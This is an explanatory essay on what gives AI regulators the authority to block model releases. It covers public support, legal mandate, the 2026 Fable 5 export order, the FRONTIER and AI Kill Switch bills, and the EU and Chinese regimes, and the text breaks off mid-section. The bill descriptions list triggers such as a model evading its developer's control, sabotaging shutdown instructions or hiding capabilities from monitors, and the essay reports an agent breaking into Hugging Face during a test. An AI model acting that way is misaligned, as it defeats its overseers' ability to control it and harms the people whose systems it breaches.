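# Public support as a source of authority for bodies that can block AI deployments

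## What it means to have the authority to block an AI system

Blocking power is the legal power to prevent, suspend or reverse the release of an AI system. Some public bodies already hold it, and many proposals would create more of them. The officials who use this power are usually appointed, not elected. They can block a system even though the company that built it wants to sell it and a majority of the public may want to use it. People have long asked what could give appointees this kind of authority in courts, central banks and drug regulators.

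On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users lost Fable 5, the most powerful model the company offered to the general public, for nearly three weeks, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after the company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who signed the order, was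 appointed by an elected president. It is unknown whether most Americans wanted the model back, because no pollster seems to have asked them.

### Legal power, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Saying that the Commerce Department "had the authority" to do this could mean that the law gave it the power. It could also mean that the department had legitimacy, which is the moral right to make binding decisions, whatever people think of it, or that it had perceived legitimacy, which means the public believed it had that right. In *Author’s Response*, the constitutional lawyer Fallon (2020) distinguished legal, moral and sociological legitimacy in much the same way for the US Supreme Court. The moral standard applies to any organisation that governs, whether a state, an agency or a town council, according to the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy*.

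The word "legitimacy" can be confusing because many social scientists use it to mean people's belief that an authority is rightful. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its subjects have a certain faith in it. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) uses the word this way in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* when he warns that AI systems may perform well and still lack legitimacy. He means that the public may not accept them, which is a prediction about opinion. A philosopher who wrote the same sentence would be making a moral claim that no survey could settle.

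One way to understand "binding" comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a legitimate authority's order replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Suppose a company's own tests convince it that a model is safe, but a body blocks the model. If the body is only a well-informed adviser, the company may weigh the body's opinion against its own and go ahead. If the body has legitimacy in Raz's sense, the company should stop weighing and comply, at least within the limits of what the body may rightly order. A block can therefore be legitimate and mistaken. Fallon makes this point about courts, arguing that people can owe respect to a judgment they think is wrong, and that a standard only correct rulings could meet would be useless when everyone expects some errors.

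A body can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, the officials who enforced the pass laws in apartheid South Africa had legal power but no moral right to it, and few of the Black South Africans they policed believed they had that right.

Perceived legitimacy is rarer without legal or moral legitimacy, and an invented case shows it most clearly. Suppose the five largest AI companies set up a "National Model Safety Board" with an official-looking seal, and the public comes to believe that the board may order a small competitor's product off the market. No statute gives the board that power, and a panel that serves a firm's rivals has no moral claim to it either. Fallon gives Nazi Germany in the 1930s as an example of a regime that people believed was legitimate but that had no moral right to rule, though that regime also controlled the law. Meta's Oversight Board,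 a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is a milder, real parallel to the invented board. Abiri argues that imitating a court in this way can make a company's moderation of speech more acceptable, but doesn't explain why the company should have so much power over speech.

As an example of legitimacy without legal power or public support, suppose an elected parliament sets up an AI regulator by a fair procedure. Soldiers then seize power, abolish the regulator by decree, and use state television to persuade the country that the regulator was a fraud. Its commissioners now have no public support and no legal power that any court will enforce. On most accounts that ground the right to govern in democratic authorisation, they keep whatever right they had.

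*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) gives a reason to question this last example. It describes a town that appoints a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only the people chosen, and nobody keeps a record. When a constable tells a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, Lazar doubts that the passer-by has any reason to obey, since the constable cannot back up the claim to authority. The town has tried to create an authority and failed. If that is right, authority depends in part on what people are able to know, and legitimacy is not wholly separate from belief. But Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen could find out whether a body has the right to rule, not that most citizens have got the answer right. The deposed regulator meets this requirement as long as the records of its founding survive. Legitimacy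 need not change with public opinion, but a body whose credentials nobody can check has a problem that wise decisions cannot fix.

The Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 order in a letter that cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. An early analysis in Just Security noted that the department had often sent such private letters to semiconductor exporters, but it was disputable whether the law covered a chatbot. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter named the models themselves and no particular outputs, which fits badly with rules about the "export" and "release" of controlled items. In its first days the order also did poorly on Lazar's test, because the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Even the company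 received no specific details of the security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied anyway. Philosophers call a body that secures obedience a *de facto* authority, but obedience alone is not evidence that the body has a right to it.

### Specific and diffuse support

The political scientist David Easton divided public support into two kinds in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) and returned to the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is approval of a body based on its recent decisions, while diffuse support is loyalty that persists even when people dislike a decision. Easton pictured diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill, which a body fills over years and draws on when it does something unpopular. He counted belief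 in a body's legitimacy as one form of diffuse support and trust as another. Trust differs from belief in legitimacy because a citizen may accept that a regulator has the right to decide and still expect it to decide badly.

A body that can block AI systems can't rely on specific support, which depends on people approving of its decisions. When it lets a good product through, users notice the product. When it stops a dangerous one, the harm doesn't happen, and nobody can identify who would have suffered it. People do notice that they can't have a tool they wanted, and the company has every reason to remind them. Each block therefore tends to lower approval of the body, even when the block is right. Authority is needed only when people disagree, and the body's standing matters when the company and much of the public think it has made a mistake. Specific support is, by definition, scarce then.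 An agency has no army and usually no voters of its own. If it also lacks goodwill, the company will delay complying, and legislators will find it easy to override the block.

Diffuse and specific support are harder to tell apart in a survey than to define. Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus, who studied opinion about the US Supreme Court, counted the belief that a court does its work impartially and competently as diffuse support. Easton noted that under a rival classification this belief is only a form of specific support, which would explain why it was so closely correlated with people's views on policy. Polls about an AI regulator face the same problem, because a respondent who calls the regulator competent may mean only that it hasn't yet blocked anything she uses.

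A body that can block AI deployments has to build its public support. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation*, a study based on interviews with the same West Germans twice between 1974 and 1976, found that attitudes to the political system responded to how satisfied people were. It found no support for the hypothesis that people acquire loyalty to the system when young and keep it through adulthood, however the system performs. The study covered a whole political system over two years, and a single agency may fare differently. But if anything, a new agency should be more exposed to dissatisfaction, since nobody grew up with it. It would have to issue its first unpopular block with little public support in reserve.

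### The power, the body and the block

People can support the existence of a power to block AI systems, the body that holds that power, or a particular block, and supporting one does not imply supporting another. Easton discussed a similar case, Watergate, which he thought threatened confidence in the office of the presidency as well as in one president.

Suppose that a company has built an assistant called Larkspur, and that several million people have tried a preview and liked it. A Model Safety Commission tests it before release. In a handful of attempts its testers get Larkspur to help them break into a hospital's network, and the commission refuses to let the company release it. A pollster then puts three questions to the public:

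| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a public body be able to block unsafe AI systems? | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| Do you trust the Model Safety Commission to make such decisions? | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Was it right to block Larkspur? | 31% | 57% | 12% |

The company and the commission can both truthfully claim public support, since 57 per cent of people oppose the block and 70 per cent want somebody to have the power the commission used. These figures add up to 127 per cent, so at least 27 per cent of the public must hold both opinions. The opinions are consistent, because a person can want the power to exist and think it was used at the wrong time. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026. In a quotation carried by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it backed a government power to block unsafe deployments through a fair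 and transparent statutory process, while objecting to the block it had just received.

What the 27 per cent do next probably depends on their answer to the middle question. Those who trust the commission may complain and wait for a safer version. Those who don't have a reason to ask their representatives to override it or give the power to someone else. A poll that asks only whether someone should be able to block AI systems doesn't measure this trust, so it is weak evidence that the public will support a given regulator when it blocks one.

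### Forms of blocking power and the burden of proof

A blocking power can take several legal forms, which differ in when they apply and who has to prove what. Legislatures can decide who bears the burden of proof, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

| Form | When it applies | Who bears the burden of proof | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Before the public can use the system | The developer, who must show that the system meets the standard | The system stays off the market |
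| Suspension | Usually after release, for a limited time | The body, though often only to the level of reasonable grounds for concern | The system may stay off while the body investigates |
| Recall | After release, permanently or until the developer fixes the fault | The body, which must show a defect, a breach of the rules or an unacceptable risk | The system stays on the market |
| Court order | Before or after release | Whoever asks the court for the order | Things stay as they are |

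In the United States, a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the Consumer Product Safety Commission ordinarily has to make its case at a hearing before it can force a company to recall a toaster. Who has the burden of proof matters a good deal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because tests of such models often leave room for argument. If two regulators had the same test results and the same doubts, one that issued licences would keep the model off the market, while one that ordered recalls would have to leave it on.

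A real order can fit more than one row. The Fable 5 order was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as a suspension because people were already using the model. It also shifted the burden to Anthropic, which needed permission to offer a product that had been on sale the day before.

Courts can suspend a block as well as support one. In a separate dispute, Anthropic challenged the Defence Secretary's decision to label it a supply chain risk. An appeals court refused to pause the label because the company had "not satisfied the stringent requirements" for that relief, but a federal judge in parallel proceedings granted a preliminary injunction that paused it, News Anyway reported. Anthropic bore the burden in both proceedings because it was the party seeking a change.

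The form of a body's blocking power probably also affects how much diffuse support it needs. A recall is likely to need more than a licence refusal, since most people have never tried a product that is refused a licence, but they may have built their work around one that is recalled and are likely to complain to the officials who ordered the recall.

### Four views of where the right comes from

There are four main views about what could entitle a body to use any of these powers. On the mandate view, the right comes from an elected legislature, which gives the body its task and powers by statute. On the expertise view, it comes from the body's ability to judge the risks of AI systems better than companies, politicians or voters can. Defenders of public backing say it comes from the support of the people who must live with the body's decisions. Opponents of a general veto say no body should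 have one, even with a sound statute, able scientists and strong public support.

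## Who can stop an AI system now, and who would under current proposals

The European Commission, China's internet regulator and the US Commerce Department can already keep an AI model from the public. Two bills in Congress would give a cabinet secretary a similar power. Anthropic would rather have a judge decide. At least one AI company lets a committee of directors delay its releases. Most of the public bodies rely on a statute and take advice from experts, so the mandate view and the expertise view overlap a good deal in practice.

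### Powers already in force in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the Commission, the Union's executive, the sole enforcer of its rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

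Read literally, the EU's AI Act makes it easier for the European Commission to justify recalling a model than asking for measures to reduce its risk. The Commission can ask for such measures only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm of the kind the most capable models might cause. To restrict or recall a model, it need only consider the step "necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts would probably resist this literal reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall over missing paperwork hardly would be.

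National governments nominate the commissioners, and the elected European Parliament approves them as a group. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a dangerous model but cannot block one. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. The Parliament and the national governments could override a decision by changing the law, but this would be slow, and ordinarily the Commission itself would have to propose the change.

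It is unclear whether the Commission has used its Article 93 power yet. A recall of a popular model would be hard to hide, but the article doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests. If a developer delayed a European launch after talks with the AI Office, there might be no public record of it.

China checks systems before release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, a company needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this is a registration system, and a chatbot that isn't on the regulator's list cannot lawfully open to the general public. A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test their models. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90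 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The first risk the standard lists is content that violates "core socialist values", so the regulator can block a chatbot over political content alone.

The law lets a company ask for an administrative review or sue. But the Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so a court that overruled it would be overruling the party. The Measures cite national statutes as their basis, just as the European Commission cites the AI Act, but Chinese voters did not choose their legislators in competitive elections. That matters a great deal if a mandate has to come from an elected legislature.

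### What the US executive has done without a new law

The United States has no comparable statute. As of 2 December 2026, states were still moving ahead with AI regulation "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The executive branch has relied on an executive order and export law.

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 two days before House members released a draft AI law on 4 June, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, a commentary by the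 AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026), reports that the White House later said it would keep the framework secret. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments.

Participation is voluntary, since a president cannot create a licensing system by executive order unless a statute already authorises it. The review is not strictly a blocking power, because nothing in the order lets the government forbid a launch once the thirty days run out. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout, De Mooy found that no one had defined when the thirty days begin or what would justify an extension. Only about 100 approved organisations had access, and the government had not published how it chose them. She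 thinks that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. If so, the government can obtain a delay by pressure alone, and a company that gives in has no formal decision to appeal against.

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department issued a compulsory order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its licence requirement covered only foreign nationals, so Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. They lost access only because Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody. Access returned on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the restriction, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Until then, the department could have answered Americans' complaints by pointing to Anthropic's decision, and Anthropic could have answered them by pointing to the department's order.

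The department reversed the order itself. The president could have told it to, or Congress could have passed a statute to do so. A court could have done much less than usual, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies. The department's authority was a delegated mandate from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, when Congress passed the act to control exports of goods and technology that could threaten national security. Whether officials should have such wide discretion is a separate question, and opponents of a general veto have the most to say about it.

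### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create an emergency procedure allowing the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

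The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

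The bill is less clear about how soon the harm has to be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a present risk of a later disaster, so a secretary could suspend a model today because of an attack it might make possible in three years. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, seems to have understood the bill more narrowly. Its statement welcoming the bill asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026). A court might well agree with Fathom, since on the literal reading the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. The sponsors should settle the point in the text, because it determines whether the secretary has a power for emergencies or something close to a general veto over dangerous models.

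The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. Suppose the secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model is too dangerous and serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, at the latest. If the developer asks for a hearing on 5 March, the secretary must hold one and rule by 4 April. At the hearing the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final ruling. If the secretary confirms the block on 4 April and issues a final order with written findings, the model stays blocked until 3 July. The secretary may then renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as the facts support a new finding.

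The federal district court in Washington could set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit, but the block would stand in the meantime unless the court suspended it. No court could review a provisional order before the final one was issued, except on a claim that the act itself was unconstitutional, so a block as long as the Fable 5 withdrawal could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

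The bill gives experts a role in this procedure but leaves the decision to the secretary. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary appoints, but may ignore the advice. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private evaluators, who must refer a model to the secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary is a politician or a politician's ally whom the president can dismiss at any time. Congress could choose an independent regulator instead, although *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss such officials, bears on how independent it could be.

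Under the bill, Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones. Users could therefore lose access to a model for six weeks without any right to read the order. This is still an improvement on the letter of June 2026, because anyone could read the statute and see who had the power and on what conditions.

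The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other authority to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a different reason, such as espionage, could argue that export law still applied, so it is hard to tell whether the bill would have prevented the Fable 5 order. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the under secretary would have no authority over those models until Congress amended the act.

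The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte wanted a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could reach the floor in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Trahan began to rework the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes, according to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee from January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors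 have to start again.

Trahan's main change affects whether states could block AI models. The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties on AI developers in several areas, including any requirement for approval before release that relates to catastrophic risk. California, for example, could not set up its own licensing agency for such risks. In an outline of 19 November, Trahan proposed to let more protective state laws stand, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the final wording matches the outline, a state might be able to create a body that could block a model the federal government had allowed.

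### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other US House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), deals with systems that have already misbehaved. It would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict a system or shut it down after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

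An incident could involve at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct that nobody intended. Harmless conduct could also count if a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, hides what it can do from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That last category is very wide and might include a customer-service agent that kept granting refunds against instructions. However, the secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which would rule out shutting down the whole model over some refunds.

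The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a service offered to others. It also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was taking part in an internal test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill may not cover the event that prompted it.

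A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as denied if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go straight to the D.C. Circuit, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make it wait for a final order. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it, and defying it could cost $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee on 26 November. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

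### A judge, a new agency or an outright ban

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would take the decision to suspend a model away from the executive. The Commerce Department could only ask for a suspension, and a judge of the federal district court in Washington would decide. The grounds, which resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, are an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its creator's control. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model, according to The News International. Outside evaluators from a government registry could assess the companies, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

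Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can shut off a model first, and the company then has to persuade a court that the secretary acted unlawfully. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on until the government persuaded a court to shut it off. Companies have an obvious interest in the second arrangement, and Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted. The draft has an advantage for anyone who distrusts political appointees, because federal judges hold office for life and need not fear a president who dislikes a ruling. But few judges could tell on their own whether a model makes a biological weapon easier to build, so they would depend on the evaluators and on the two sides' experts.

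Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is one of two prominent company leaders who have proposed new institutions instead. He favours an industry-funded standards body. Industry funding alone would not give such a body the power to block products; it would also need legal backing. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, can bar a broker from working only because federal law requires brokers to belong to such a body and puts it under a government commission, which can overturn its penalties.

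Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested an AI agency modelled on aviation regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has to certify a new type of airliner before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it can ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A similar AI agency would issue licences, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer. That is close to the reverse of Anthropic's October draft. Congress would have to pass a law to create the agency, and by early December it had not passed any comprehensive AI law.

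The Senate's work is at an earlier stage. Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz of Texas were revising a 2023 AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, which relied on a Politico report with unnamed sources. This describes liability but does not show that anyone would gain the power to block a deployment. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, when the Democrats take over.

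Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September that they would introduce a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities or could dominate humans, WLRN reported. Under a ban, elected lawmakers would decide to prohibit these systems themselves instead of leaving that decision to appointees. But appointees would still have to decide whether a given system met the definition, and companies would dispute those decisions.

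California has taken expert advice on AI without giving the experts the power to stop a release. Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group on frontier models after he vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024. The group recommended more transparency and independent evaluation, and legislators drew on its report for a 2025 statute, SB 53. The state's attorney general enforces the statute through fines, but it gives no one the power to stop a release.

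### Company boards

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, that can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general set conditions under which the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, has less direct control. It can choose a majority of the directors but does not rule on each release.

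Such a committee has a clear right to overrule the company's managers because the company set it up and agreed to be bound by it, and a firm needs nobody's permission to keep its own product off the market. But because this authority comes from the company, OpenAI's directors cannot block a model from Google, and a board that can create a safety committee can usually weaken it or replace its members. In OpenAI's case, the attorney general's conditions make that harder, so part of the committee's strength comes from an elected official outside the company.

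### The bodies compared

The last column gives the authority that each body claims, or would claim if Congress created it. The entries for the standards body and the aviation-style agency assume that they would follow the models of the brokers' regulator and the Federal Aviation Administration, respectively.

| Body | Who created it, or would | What triggers a block | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Authority claimed |
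|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU treaties; the AI Act gave it this power | A measure it considers "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | EU courts | Statute, with expert advice |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | The Chinese state and Communist Party | A public service fails, or skips, assessment and filing | The regulator | Formally, administrative review or a court | National statutes and party leadership |
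| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The president | No formal block; up to 30 days' access before release | NSA director decides which models are covered | The president; companies may decline | Presidential office and security expertise |
| Commerce Department, June 2026 order | Congress, through a 2018 export law | National security concerns, not published in detail at first | The department | The department, the president or Congress; courts only narrowly | Statute |
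| Commerce secretary, FRONTIER Act | Congress | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The secretary | The secretary; federal courts after a final order | Statute, with expert advice |
| Homeland security secretary, AI Kill Switch Act | Congress | A "covered incident" has occurred | The secretary, through the cybersecurity director | The secretary or the D.C. Circuit | Statute |
| Federal judge, Anthropic's draft | Congress | Imminent threat of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A district judge in Washington | Presumably an appeal court | Statute and judicial independence |
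| Industry-funded standards body (Hassabis) | Industry, with a statute if it is to bind anyone | Failure to meet a standard | The body | A government supervisor | Expertise |
| Aviation-style agency (Amodei) | Congress | No certificate, or a danger found later | The agency | Courts | Statute and expertise |
| California's working group | The governor | None; it only advised | Nobody | Not applicable | Expertise |
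| OpenAI's safety committee | The company, with conditions from an attorney general | Safety concerns about a release | The committee's directors | Probably the board that appoints them, within those conditions | The company's consent |

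## The view that authority comes from an elected legislature's mandate

Supporters of the mandate view think a regulator's block on an AI system binds the developer because elected lawmakers gave the regulator its task and powers, and can take them back. On this view, the block is binding even if the developer disagrees with it and most of the public dislikes it, just as companies have to pay taxes they would have set lower because an elected legislature passed the tax law.

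### From voters to a block

The mandate reaches the regulator in stages. In the Larkspur example, voters elect a legislature, which passes a Model Safety Act. The act sets a goal, creates the Model Safety Commission and lets it block the release of systems that fail its tests. The government appoints commissioners under the act's procedure. The commission then tests Larkspur and blocks it.

Each stage gets its authority from the one before, so an earlier fault undermines the final block. If one party rigged the election, the act gives the commission no democratic authority. If the act covers only biological weapons, the commission had no right to block Larkspur for helping hackers. If the commission skipped a hearing that the act requires, it had no right to issue the block, however dangerous Larkspur is.

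Courts can set aside a block that the statute doesn't authorise. Legislators can question the commissioners, cut their budget, amend the act or abolish the commission, and voters can replace the legislators. So the 57 per cent who opposed the Larkspur block have a remedy, although they would have to persuade representatives who also know that 70 per cent want a public body to have the power to block deployments. Supporters of the mandate view see this as a strength because poll respondents don't have to reconcile their answers, while a legislator who votes to release Larkspur has to defend the vote if a hospital's network then goes down.

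### Why a legislature would tie its own hands

A legislature could in principle vote on each model itself, but it lacks the time and technical knowledge, which is one reason to delegate. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996) and *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that lawmakers also delegate to make their promises credible.

Suppose legislators announce in January that no model may go on sale if it helps people make dangerous viruses. A company must decide whether to spend $200 million on safeguards. If it doesn't, then in October, a month before an election, it will have a popular model that the rule forbids it to sell, and thousands of jobs will depend on the launch. The legislators' best choice at that point will be to make an exception. The company can foresee this in January, so it doesn't pay for the safeguards.

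In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this kind of problem, in which the best policy to announce is not the best one to carry out when the time comes. Legislators can avoid this problem by giving the decision to people who gain nothing from an exception. Majone concluded that they should choose a delegate whose preferences differ from their own, since a commission as keen on popular products as the legislature would make the same exceptions. The commitment can also protect developers. A company about to spend billions on a model would want some assurance that ministers won't withdraw it over one alarming news story.

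In *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (2002), Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet described a body's freedom of action as the powers politicians have given it minus the controls they have kept. An agent works under close control, while a trustee has so much freedom that politicians can't readily steer or overrule it. The US commerce secretary is an agent because the president can dismiss the secretary at any time. The European Commission is closer to a trustee when it enforces the AI Act, because ordinarily only the Commission can propose an amendment removing its powers.

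Thatcher and Stone Sweet also listed blame avoidance as a motive for delegation, since politicians want someone else to be blamed for unpopular decisions. This is a problem for the mandate view, because lawmakers who create an AI regulator for that reason have authorised its blocks in law but avoided making the judgement that was supposed to give those blocks their authority.

Majone's argument also conflicts with the mandate view, because a promise is credible only if it is hard to break, but lawmakers must be able to withdraw a mandate for it to be democratic. Both conditions can be met as long as an override requires a public vote on a new law rather than just a telephone call from a minister. The company in the example couldn't count on getting a new law passed by November, but elected lawmakers could still make the final decision.

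### Tucker's principles

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, set out principles for deciding which powers a democracy may give to officials insulated from daily politics. He wrote the book partly because he was concerned about how much power central bankers like him had acquired. Applied to a body that blocks AI systems, his principles favor a narrow remit over a broad one.

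Tucker would insulate a body from politics only where politicians have trouble keeping a commitment. The October example suggests that they would have trouble keeping one about dangerous models, at least when the models are popular. He would also require society's preferences to be fairly settled. Hardly anybody wants a chatbot that can help a terrorist make a virus, but people disagree considerably about political bias, job losses and companion chatbots for teenagers.

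The body's tools should be likely to work, and outside experts should be able to check what it does. A block works well on a model that runs on a company's own computers, since the company can switch the model off, but badly on one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Many of the best-informed outside experts work for AI companies.

An insulated body shouldn't make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. This rule is hard to follow, because blocking one company's best model sends its customers to a rival, and someone has to weigh a small chance of disaster against the medicines a model might help to find. Lawmakers could do that weighing themselves by setting the acceptable level of risk in the statute, leaving the body to judge whether a model exceeds it. A body that could block any model "contrary to the public interest" would have to decide how much risk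 is acceptable in each case.

Tucker also asked whether the legislature could oversee the body. That requires committee staff who receive the safety evaluations and can understand them. The White House's framework for reviewing models before release does badly on this test because it is secret. Finally, society should be able to reward the officials with esteem, so that they care more about their reputation for doing the job well than about pleasing anyone. A new AI regulator would have little prestige to offer, and its staff could earn several times their salary at the companies they supervise.

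Tucker also advised that the statute should set out the body's purposes, powers and limits, who takes decisions and by what procedure, and how the public can follow them. The body should publish the principles on which it will use its discretion. Lawmakers should also decide in advance what happens when an emergency takes the body to the limit of its powers. In June 2026 no statute settled this for dangerous AI models, and the Commerce Department used export law instead.

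### Can lawmakers state a goal they can monitor?

Tucker's most demanding principle is that the legislature must give the body a clear goal and be able to tell whether the body is meeting it. Many central banks have an inflation target of 2 per cent, and government statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. If inflation reaches 9 per cent, anyone can see that the bank has missed its target.

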